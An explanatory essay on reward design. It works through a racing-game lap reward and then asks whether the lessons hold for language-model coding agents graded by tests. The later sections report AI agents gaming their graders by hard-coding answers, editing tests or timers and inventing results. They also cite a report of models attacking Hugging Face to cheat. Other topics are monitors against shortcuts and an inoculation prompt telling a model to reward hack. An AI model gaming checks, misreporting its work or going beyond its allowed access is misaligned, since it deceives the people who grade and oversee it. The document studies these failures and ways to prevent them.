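The designer should first write down the result they want, without any hints about how to get it. Here that is a valid lap in the shortest time, so the true reward is −0.1 at every step until the car finishes. Before discounting, the return for a clean lap is minus its time in seconds. If the car hasn't finished after 300 seconds, the attempt ends. OpenAI's boat circled in its lagoon because the designers had started from the points the game awarded instead of the result of the race.

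Counting the reward in seconds lets the designer compare every penalty with the time the offence saves. A large bonus for finishing would distort this comparison. With a discount factor of 0.999, a bonus of 200 loses 0.2 for each step of delay, so a second saved near the finish would be worth about three points instead of one.

A beginner that never finishes gets −300 whatever it does, so it can't learn anything from the true reward alone. The designer can add shaping with a potential equal to minus the seconds still to go at 50 metres per second, which is −100 at the start, −50 halfway and 0 at the finish. Ignoring discounting, moving five metres forward adds 0.1 to the reward and moving five metres back subtracts 0.1. The potential also has to be 0 when an attempt ends in any other way. The added rewards then cancel except for the starting value, so they total 100 in every run. The designer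 can test the code by scoring each recorded run with and without shaping and checking that the difference is always 100.

The state should include the number of completed laps and the last checkpoint passed. Three checkpoints, a quarter of a lap apart, are enough here. The lap count can fall below zero, so a car that backs over the line at the start is at −0.001 laps, not 0.999. A lap counts only if the car passes the three checkpoints in order and then crosses the line. *Mario Kart Wii* keeps no list of the checkpoints passed, which helps make the ultra shortcut possible. The state should also include the time left, because the agent's return depends on the time limit.

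The program then has to reject impossible movements. At 80 metres per second, the car covers at most 8 metres in a step, or 0.0016 of a lap. If its measured position changes by more than that in either direction, the program keeps the old position. On this circuit, the quarter-lap jump that karts get from the wall on Choco Mountain would be 1,250 metres, or 156 times the limit. The limit needs a small margin because a car on the inside of a fast bend gains slightly more distance along the centre line than it drives. If the centre line has a radius of 220 metres and the car is 5 metres inside it, 8 metres of driving counts as 8.2.

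A car can still cut a slow corner without breaking the limit. Suppose it crosses the grass inside a hairpin with a radius of 20 metres, passing 5 metres from the centre of the bend at 20 metres per second. Its position on the centre line then advances at 80 metres per second, which is just within the limit. The designer therefore has to penalise cutting, and the penalty should exceed what a cut can gain. Once under way, a good driver on this circuit never goes slower than 20 metres per second, so no metre of road takes longer than 0.05 seconds. A penalty of 0.05 for every metre of centre line that the car passes with three or more tyres off the course outweighs the time saved on that stretch, even if the cut itself took no time. For example, a car that saves 0.2 seconds by cutting a 120-metre corner receives a penalty of 6.

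The same method can set the penalty for touching walls. The *Gran Turismo* agents used walls to get round corners until a penalty that grew with the square of their speed removed the advantage. Suppose a corner takes 7.5 seconds with proper braking, but only 5 if the car slides along the outer wall for two seconds at 60 metres per second. If each second of contact adds a penalty of 0.001 × speed² seconds, the slide saves 2.5 seconds but adds 7.2. Brushing the wall for a fifth of a second at 20 metres per second adds only 0.08. Contact with other cars would need a separate penalty. Sony AI found that an early agent penalised for every collision sometimes braked or gave way when opponents came near, which rivals could have learned to exploit.

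Players of *Mario Kart World* have repeatedly found places where falling makes them respawn far ahead. To prevent this, if the program loses track of the car for five seconds, it puts the car, stationary, at the last position it accepted and keeps the clock running. It also clears the car's previous coordinates, as *SuperTuxKart* does after a rescue.

Finally, a crash must not stop the clock. If it did, a car that drove into a wall after five seconds would score −5 and beat every honest lap. The wreck therefore stays on the track and loses 0.1 per step until the limit, on top of a charge of 100 for the crash. (The simulator can skip the waiting and subtract the discounted total at once.)

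The 300-second limit is part of this task, but many time limits exist only to keep training manageable. When the agent reaches one of those, the training program shouldn't treat it as a real ending, or the agent will learn to expect no reward after that point. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suspect in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that most time limits in research on self-driving cars are of this kind, though they could rarely find out how the training programs had handled them.

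### Seven test runs

The designer can now drive or script a few runs whose ranking nobody would dispute, and add up the rewards for each. The table compares the finished reward with a naive one, which gives 100 times each increase in measured lap progress and subtracts 10 for a crash. Returns are undiscounted and exclude the constant 100 that comes from shaping.

| Test run | What the car does | Naive reward | Finished reward |
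|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lap | Finishes in 100 seconds | 100 | −100 |
| Wall grinding | Slides along one wall and finishes in 97.5 seconds | 100 | −104.7 |
| Cut corner | Cuts one 120-metre corner and finishes in 99.8 seconds | 100 | −105.8 |
| Standing still | Stays parked until the limit | 0 | −300 |
| Back and forth | Crosses the line backward and forward every 4 seconds | about 7,500 | −300 |
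| Reverse lap | Drives one lap backward, then waits | about 100 | −300 |
| Crash halfway | Hits a wall after 50 seconds | 40 | −400 |

Under the naive reward, shuttling over the line earns the most by a wide margin, because each backward crossing takes measured progress from almost 0 to almost 1. For the same reason, a reverse lap earns as much as a valid one. Crashing also earns more than staying parked. The finished reward ranks the valid lap first, then the two flawed laps, then the three runs that achieve nothing, and the crash last. With other cars on the track, most people would rank the reverse lap below the parked car, so the designer would need to add a penalty for driving the wrong way.

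The test set should include the most tempting version of each offence. Suppose a ten-metre cut across a chicane lets the car join a long straight at 60 metres per second instead of 40. If the car gains 10 metres per second every second up to its top speed, it covers the next 240 metres in 3.25 seconds instead of 4. The penalty for cutting ten metres is only 0.5, so this lap scores −99.75 and beats the honest one. The penalty did not account for time saved after the car returned to the road. Doubling it at the chicane, as Wurman and colleagues did at Sarthe, lowers the score to −100.25.

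Training uses discounted returns, so the designer should repeat the test with the agent's discount factor. At 0.99 per step, the honest lap and the parked car both score −10.00, because rewards more than a minute away barely affect the return. Shaping can't separate them, since it adds the same 100 to both. At 0.999, the honest lap scores −63, the parked car −95 and the crash −156, which ranks them correctly, with clear gaps.

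### Knox's eight checks

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of examination into eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What the designer asks | Result for the lap reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | Progress counts only through the potential |
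| Preference order | Does it rank pairs of runs as people would? | Yes, for the seven test runs |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does it accept for each success? | Two |
| Learnable loophole | Does an odd run score higher than the same run without the odd part? | It did at the chicane |
| Missing attribute | Does anything that matters cost nothing? | Tyre wear does |
| Redundant attribute | Does one event incur two charges? | A crash into a wall also counts as contact |
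| Trial and error | Did anyone tune the reward to improve an agent's learning? | No |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the reward, endings, discount factor and step length? | Yes |

To measure risk tolerance, the designer looks for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. With honest laps at −100, crashes at −400 and parking at −300,

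−100p − 400(1 − p) = −300

so p is one third. The reward would rather have a car that crashes on two attempts out of three than one that stays parked. That may be acceptable in a game. If the designer wants the agent to drive only when it succeeds at least 95% of the time, the charge for a crash has to rise from 100 to 3,800.

Penalties this high can stop an agent from ever learning to drive. A beginner crashes nearly every time, so staying parked scores better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. If the crash penalty in the lap reward starts at zero, crashing scores the same as staying parked, and any chance of finishing makes driving worthwhile. The penalty for touching a wall should start low too. At a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that touches a wall on half of all steps scores about −108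 at best by driving round the track, compared with −95 for parking.

Knox and colleagues also explain why progress shouldn't be the true reward. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. If the reward is the share of the route covered, both average one half, although most passengers would prefer the second. The lap reward favors the second pattern, giving −300 to a car that always stops halfway and an average of −200 to one that finishes half the time and otherwise stays parked.

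### What the checks found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers that trained agents to drive. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping, and could argue that two more did. The added rewards encouraged habits such as staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes, all of which are sometimes bad driving. In one of the papers, about a racing game, Jaritz and colleagues admitted that their cars didn't take the best line through corners, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track.

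Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight identified which part of the reward was shaping or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

They could estimate returns for nine of the ten rewards, and compared a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards preferred the crash. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre toward the destination earned 1 and total damage to the car cost 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, the results were:

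| Drive | Distance | Gain in speed | Damage | Leaving the lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crash halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even under the two rewards that scored parking higher, a car could crash often and still outscore a parked one. Under the stricter of the two, driving outscored parking as long as the car averaged at least about a kilometre per collision. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 times as far between crashes.

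These figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and on leaving out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. The racing game also shouldn't have to meet the safety standards of a public road. But a different route length wouldn't reverse the order in the CARLA example unless the crash came within the first metre or so, since any longer drive earns more reward than the crash penalty takes away.

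Such rewards give agents little reason to avoid a risk and no reason to refuse a trip they probably won't survive. Agents trained on them don't necessarily crash on purpose, because a completed trip usually earns more than a crash.

### Designing by trial and error

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed also worked this way.

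To study its effects, Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible fed. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

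Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, trained new agents and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between two rankings never exceeded 0.12. One reward kept agents fed for about 13,000 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,000 with 0.8. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

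A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until an agent does well may be fitting it to one algorithm and one set of settings. Hand-made test runs avoid this problem because their undiscounted returns don't depend on which algorithm the designer later chooses.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and train an agent on the grid. 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these faulty rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier arrangements, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. 97% of participants used shaping, although every available algorithm could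 learn from the plain task score.

The rewards were faulty mainly because people scored each state by how good it seemed, without adding up what an agent could collect over time. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, which they considered best, −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which they considered worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed acceptable. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

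Someone designing a lap reward makes the same mistake by giving 1 for every step on the road and −1 for every step on the grass. Each number seems reasonable, but a car parked on the road collects 3,000 before the time limit, while a car that drives a full lap in 1,000 steps collects at most 1,000. The designer can find this fault in seconds by adding up the reward for a parked car.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second version freely, as long as they judge the agent by the first. The study covers only one small task with a known correct score, and an hour is less time than most designers have. But choosing four numbers should also be much easier than designing a reward for a race.

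There are good reasons to change the true reward after watching an agent. At the chicane, for example, the cut showed that the penalty had left out part of what the agent gained. Knox and colleagues accept changes that correct how the reward measures the result, but they object to changing the statement of the task because the task is hard for an agent to learn.

### Exploits that took years to find

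Hand-made tests cover only the tricks somebody has thought of. In *Trackmania Nations Forever*, the finish of the track D07-Race is close to an earlier part of the road. PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip and fly over the finish line* reports that players had discussed a skip there for over a decade and mostly thought it impossible. To do the skip, the car has to take off near the second-to-last checkpoint, hit a barrier at the right angle and fly backward over the finish.

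Mein-MMO's *Player achieves impossible shortcut in Trackmania after 13 years* reports that a player called Drarker developed the idea and others tried it for more than a year before Rollin succeeded. In the successful run, Rollin was more than a second behind the record before the jump. Before that run, a designer who had listed this skip as a test would have had no recording of it to score. They could still have placed a car in the air behind the finish and checked whether the lap counted, as *Mario Kart Wii* players do when they use cheats to test a spot before they know how to reach it.

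Other shortcuts are easy once somebody thinks of them. Rollin published one on the Trackmania course D06-Obstacle in March 2021, nearly 13 years after the game's release. The car uses speed it already has to jump over an awkward part of the track. Sledziewski reports in *Gamers Needed 13 Years to Find This Obvious Shortcut in Trackmania* that new runs using the shortcut beat all ten of the previous best times within ten hours. Thousands of attempts by skilled drivers are therefore weak evidence that a course has no shortcut if they all follow the same route.

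Ultra shortcuts in *Mario Kart Wii* often needed several discoveries that were useless on their own. The first step of the DS Peach Gardens ultra was a ride along a seam in the scenery to the finish line, found in July 2013 according to MKWii TAS Wiki. Players found the other moves between December 2020 and March 2021. On Luigi Circuit, they found the first step in August 2015 and the full ultra in April 2022. Players needed more than 11 years to find ultras on the first 16 of the 31 tracks known to have one.

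### Using agents to search for exploits

Learning agents often find exploits when nobody is looking for them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers, mostly from projects with other aims. Game developers have tried to use this tendency by training agents to test games before release.

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues built small test levels at the game publisher Electronic Arts. In one level, they left a wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes it solid. The agent earned reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. At first it wandered over the whole level, but it soon learned to walk through the faulty wall. A scripted agent missed the fault because it followed a map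 of the routes the designers expected players to take.

Another level had five places where a player would get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues marked where agents were standing when their time ran out, and the marks clustered in all five places. But they had planted every fault themselves in simple levels, and the missing wall lay on a quicker route to the goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal gains nothing by testing a wall that leads nowhere useful.

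One remedy, proposed in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), is to reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. This makes them explore more of a game, but somebody still has to recognise the faults among millions of recorded moves. In *CCPT* (2022), Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues addressed this by combining curiosity with imitation. They recorded six proper routes to each of four goals on a map 500 metres across. In each attempt, a random number between 0 and 1 set the balance between imitating these routes and exploring away from them. The program then flagged attempts that reached a goal by an unfamiliar path.

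| Training method | Bugs found | Bugs flagged | Different states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and imitation in varying amounts | 13 | 13 | 1.91 million |
| Curiosity and imitation in equal amounts | 7 | 7 | 1.14 million |
| Curiosity only | 10 | 3 | 2.39 million |
| Imitation only | 1 | 0 | 0.84 million |

The agents walked through a gap in a wall, climbed over other walls, and learned to use a glitch that allowed endless jumps. Agents driven only by curiosity covered the most ground but found fewer bugs, and the program flagged only three of them. Sestini and colleagues had planted these bugs too, and they warn that their method can miss faults far from the recorded routes. The method would suit a lap reward because honest laps are easy to record, and any quick lap that differs greatly from them deserves inspection.

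In the newest of these studies, *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the ice hockey game *NHL 26* during its development by training agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper. To keep the results relevant to human players, they limited how often the agents could act and smoothed their stick movements. They first ran ordinary training 20 times from different random starting points. The agents found only two strategies, one kind of shot in nine runs and another in eleven.

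After each agent finished, they changed the reward so that the next agent earned nothing for scoring with an earlier agent's type of shot from within two metres of where that agent had taken it. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer and produced ten different strategies. When the researchers first showed results from this method to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Those exploits were still available because the experiment used an older version of the game.

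A lap designer could do the same with the places where cars leave the road. Once an agent has found a cut that increases its reward, the next agent would get no reward for a lap that leaves the road within 50 metres of that cut.

The hockey study also shows how a search can miss things. Some agents scored without shooting, in a way the researchers hadn't considered, and the program at first failed to record these goals because it only stored shots. Another agent shot from two places, but the program recorded the average position, so about a third of the shots fell outside the forbidden circle and later agents could still earn reward for them. The program also couldn't distinguish an exploit from a good shot, so a person had to decide.

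Searching again doesn't prove that a repair worked, either. Two searches from different random starting points found partly different strategies, so a new search may miss an exploit that still works. Fuchs and colleagues therefore advise testers to try the old exploit by hand after each fix. This check is easier for a lap designer if the repair changes only the reward, not the physics. The recorded run is still valid, so the designer can score it again under the new rule, see whether it now ranks below an honest lap, and keep it as an eighth test run.

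It is also hard to know when to stop searching. All the first ten rounds in the longer hockey experiment produced a usable strategy, but only three of the last eleven did, and the researchers stopped after 30. Stopping there was a sensible way to limit the work, but a run of failures doesn't mean few exploits remain. After March 2016, *Mario Kart Wii* players went more than three years without finding an ultra on a new track, and then found most of the ultras now known.

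## Do the lessons hold for language-model agents graded by tests?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and read their output. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, and the reward usually comes from unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs part of the code the agent wrote on a chosen input and checks the output.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team builds training tasks from repairs that programmers have made to public software. It separates each repair into the fix and its tests, then gives the agent the faulty software and a written description of the problem. When the agent finishes, a script runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. Before using a script, the team checks that it rejects the faulty software and accepts the repaired version, much as a lap designer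 can check a reward by scoring a few runs whose ranking is obvious.

### Tests as checkpoints

Tests sample a program's behavior at a few inputs, much as checkpoints sample a car's route at a few places, and passing every test counts as finishing. Suppose a programmer who hasn't seen the tests writes a program that gives the wrong answer for 1% of inputs. The program has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of passing 60 randomly chosen tests. An agent that can read the tests can store the 60 expected answers in a table and pass every time, even if its program is useless for any other input.

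Other parts of the lap reward have no counterpart when tests grade a program. A half-written program has no position on a centre line, so it is hard to measure how far it is from working. The lap reward can also reject a car that jumps 1,250 metres in a tenth of a second, because that exceeds the car's top speed. A sudden jump in test results isn't enough to reject a program, because a one-line correction can legitimately take it from failing every test to passing them all.

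A coding agent also has much easier access to its grader than a racing agent does. A racing agent controls only the steering and pedals, whereas a coding agent has to edit files to do its job and often works in the same folder as the tests. It can exploit a loophole by storing the expected answers or tamper with the grader by changing the tests, and both take only ordinary edits. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models went well beyond their own folder and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

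### Telling agents not to

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that models were exploiting its tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts that models such as OpenAI's o3 altered the timing function used for scoring. METR had the same problem as a speedrun moderator who trusts a timer on the player's own computer.

METR also tested whether instructions would help. Rogero reproduces the results:

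| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5, which is consistent with 20 attempts per instruction. If METR ran that few, the differences between 70% and 80% could easily be due to chance. But no instruction came close to stopping the behavior.

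A newer test, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Seven agents were asked to build prediction programs from tables of data. In two of the three kinds of task, an agent could do well on the public test by looking up answers that had leaked into the training data, but this failed on fresh data. In the third, the data contained nothing to learn, so only a program fitted to the public answers could score well. The agents hacked in 60.2% of runs without a rule against such methods and in 54.0% with one. The rule cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

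Confusion about the task doesn't explain most of these hacks. A racing agent that learns from reward alone is never told what a lap is, but a language model can read the task description. Prasad and colleagues had another model examine the clearest hacks, and it found that six of the seven agents had shown awareness of the problem in at least 88% of theirs. It made no difference when agents were asked to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it.

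Instructions can work in other settings. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 short programming problems with contradictory tests. It hacked 92% of them with a loose prompt, but only 1% with a strict prompt that included instructions to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same strict prompt, o3 still hacked 33%. On larger software projects, a strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

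### When the tests are wrong

Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions implied 2. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass had to be a hack, and the researchers could measure hacking without judging each program.

When one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large software projects but only 2.9% of the short programming problems. None of these tasks could be passed honestly, so the figures don't show how often the model would hack an ordinary one. In the software-project tasks with contradictory tests, letting models end the attempt by asking for human help cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

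Faulty tests also occur by accident. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with tests that the agents could read and edit. In nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table shows how many problems each agent answered by hard-coding, which means writing the expected answers into the program:

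| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three hard-coded far more often when the tests were faulty. A faulty test is like a compulsory checkpoint behind a wall. No driver can reach it honestly, so training rewards only those who find a way to trigger it anyway. The Qwen team therefore has a separate model inspect each task and discard those whose tests don't match the instructions. These mismatches were much more common among tasks the team's agents never solved, so a task that seems very hard may just have faulty tests.

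### Hacking when an honest solution exists

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data or finding a fault in a long log. The environment also contained shortcuts like those in many real test systems. In one case, an agent that was supposed to train a model skipped the training and reported invented results. The rate of shortcut use ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

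Protecting the grading files, limiting what agents could read and checking each step more strictly cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so these measures barely reduced the agents' honest performance.

But a low rate of taking shortcuts on easy tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on hard ones. When Thaman lengthened a typical honest solution from 12 actions to 23 without adding shortcuts, every model's rate rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, which by itself could be chance, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%. As on a racetrack, a shortcut becomes more attractive as the honest route gets longer.

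### Do more capable models hack more?

The results are mixed. They also measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing impossible tests | More capable models generally hacked more, but newer Claude models hacked less than an older one |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coding answers or changing tests | No clear trend over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models |
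| Thaman | Taking shortcuts when an honest solution exists | Within each company, models trained more heavily by reinforcement learning for reasoning hacked more |

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models hacked less, as measured by the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Part of the disagreement may come from how hacking is measured. A model needs some skill to pass an impossible test, so a weak model that tries to hack it and fails is counted as honest. A weak model can also make an honest attempt that passes simple visible tests but fails harder hidden ones, and the resulting gap may look like hacking.

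The question remains open for newer models. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, cheated more often than any other public model on the same tasks.

Thaman's clearest comparison is between two models that share a base model but were trained differently. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, hacked 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly from reinforcement learning, hacked 13.9% of the time. This is consistent with the idea that rewarding hacks teaches models to hack, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

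### Hidden tests and repeated tests

Key checkpoints stop drivers from skipping most of a lap, and retesting earlier work can have a similar effect in software. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents a series of changes to make to the same program, and most steps count only if the program also passes checks from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't pass step five by breaking what it built in step two. When the task is to make a program faster, correctness and speed are each scored 0 or 1 and the reward is their product, so a fast program that gives wrong answers earns nothing.

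Designers can also keep some tests hidden. Zhao and colleagues wrote 30 large tasks, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined features in ways the instructions already required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test joined them, grouped the results and filtered the groups.

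Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as its compiler.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. Many of the failing programs had features that worked alone but not together, which is a mistake an honest programmer could make. Still, the designer is rewarding a program that shouldn't be rewarded, whether it exploits the tests or contains an honest mistake.

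Hidden tests can miss hacks as well. Gabor and colleagues found three programs written by Claude Code that passed both the visible and hidden tests using rules of thumb that didn't solve the whole problem. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. The hidden tests also rejected four legitimate attempts, each of which failed only one of them. A language model that read the programs was better at telling hacks from legitimate attempts.

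Hiding every test from the agents brought successful hacks in Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable preserved performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still hard-code answers.

In Thaman's longer tasks, hacking rose sharply at the fifth step, which was the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see. Thaman suggests that agents took more shortcuts because they could no longer check their own work. Unlike a driver, who can follow the road without seeing the next checkpoint, these agents had nothing comparable to guide them.

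### Payment for milestones

An agent rewarded only for passing every test has nothing to learn from if it never passes them all. A possible remedy is to reward each test passed. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on three small language models, using algorithms that don't train a second network to estimate future reward. Rewarding each test sometimes sped up early learning but didn't reliably improve the final results. One model solved 40.9% of new problems on the first try with the per-test reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Another solved 44.2% with the per-test reward and 46.4% with the all-or-nothing reward.

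Pass rate was a poor measure of progress, much as straight-line distance to the next checkpoint is a poor way to rank cars. A crude program fitted to the tests may pass most of them but have no path to a full solution, while a nearly correct one may fail most of them because of one small error.

A model can also learn to collect a reward for partial success instead of solving the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0.2 for one that ran without crashing but produced a wrong answer. The model often learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer. Suppose a real attempt succeeds 10% of the time, crashes 50% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Its reward averages 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a program that always prints "0" averages at least 0.2.

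Models rewarded for separate reasoning steps can behave like the circling boat in *CoastRunners*. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model could raise its return by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its fixes rewards only the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up, as in potential-based shaping. *OpenReward* (2025) uses a simpler method, rewarding its agent for using search tools only if its final judgment is correct. The agent searched too much without that condition and too little when only the final judgment was rewarded.

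The most detailed success with milestones comes from agents that use websites. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, used a language model both to divide each task into milestones and to check which ones an agent had reached. To ask a forum about running shoes, for example, the agent had to open the right forum, start a post, write it and submit it. A separate network learned from successful attempts to estimate progress P(s), between 0 and 1. When the agent moved from state s to s′, it received

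r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the reward for completing the task and α sets the weight of the milestones. The agent completed 43.0% of 165 test tasks, compared with 35.1% for an earlier method with the same starting model and training budget. On a wider set of 812 tasks from the same websites, the figures were 30.4% and 24.0%.

This reward looks like potential-based shaping but lacks the discount factor γ in front of P(s′), and Wang and colleagues state that the usual guarantee doesn't apply. The difference is easy to calculate:

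P(s′) − P(s) = [γP(s′) − P(s)] + (1 − γ)P(s′)

The first part is the safe form, and the second is an extra reward at every step for the progress the agent has made so far. With Wang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stops three quarters of the way through would lose 0.075α per step under the safe form. The extra reward cancels that loss, so stopping carries no penalty. They found that too large an α lowered the success rate, and they chose a moderate value by experiment.

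The milestones also couldn't serve as key checkpoints. In a test of their quality, the checker recorded every milestone in only 60% of successful attempts, because agents sometimes took another valid route or the checker missed a step. Making every milestone compulsory would have rejected the other 40% of successful attempts. Of the attempts that did complete every milestone, 21% still failed.

### A monitor beside the tests

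Because tests examine only the finished program, the Qwen team also checked how agents produced it. In one set of training attempts, agents passed 60% of the time overall, 72% when they found a copy of the solution, and 47% when they tampered with the tests. Tampering may have been less useful because the team had already closed some known loopholes. Agents may also have tampered more on hard tasks.

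The team then added a monitor that looked for signs of such shortcuts in each attempt and reduced the reward when it found them. After each period of training, another model reviewed recent attempts and added new tricks to the monitor's list, much as speedrun moderators extend a list of banned glitches. The table gives averages over three software benchmarks:

| Result of an attempt | Training without the monitor | Training with the monitor |
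|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no sign of a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with signs of a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |

These numbers depend on the same monitor that shaped the training, so a trick it couldn't detect would count as an honest pass. The large rise in apparently clean passes is encouraging, but confirmation from a separate check would be stronger evidence.

The Qwen team argues that no fixed verifier can keep working as agents improve. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what users want. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are reliable but too slow for training. The team cites Skalse and colleagues when it calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained training, but the theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows only that nearly every proxy can be hacked, not that an agent will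 hack it.

### Permission to exploit

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that exploits are allowed, then removing that permission when people use the model. One such prompt, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), describes the training as partly a search for weak environments and includes the sentence "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity".

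Learning to reward hack can affect a model's behavior elsewhere. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the problem from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it substantially reduced the problem in Anthropic's own training.

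The permission works somewhat like a speedrun category. A runner who skips half a game in an "any%" run hasn't cheated, and can still follow the rules of a "glitchless" run. Some models can apparently switch between rules in the same way. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models solved arithmetic puzzles graded by a program they could alter. When their training prompt encouraged them to alter it, they did so nearly every time, but they almost never did after the researchers removed the encouragement.

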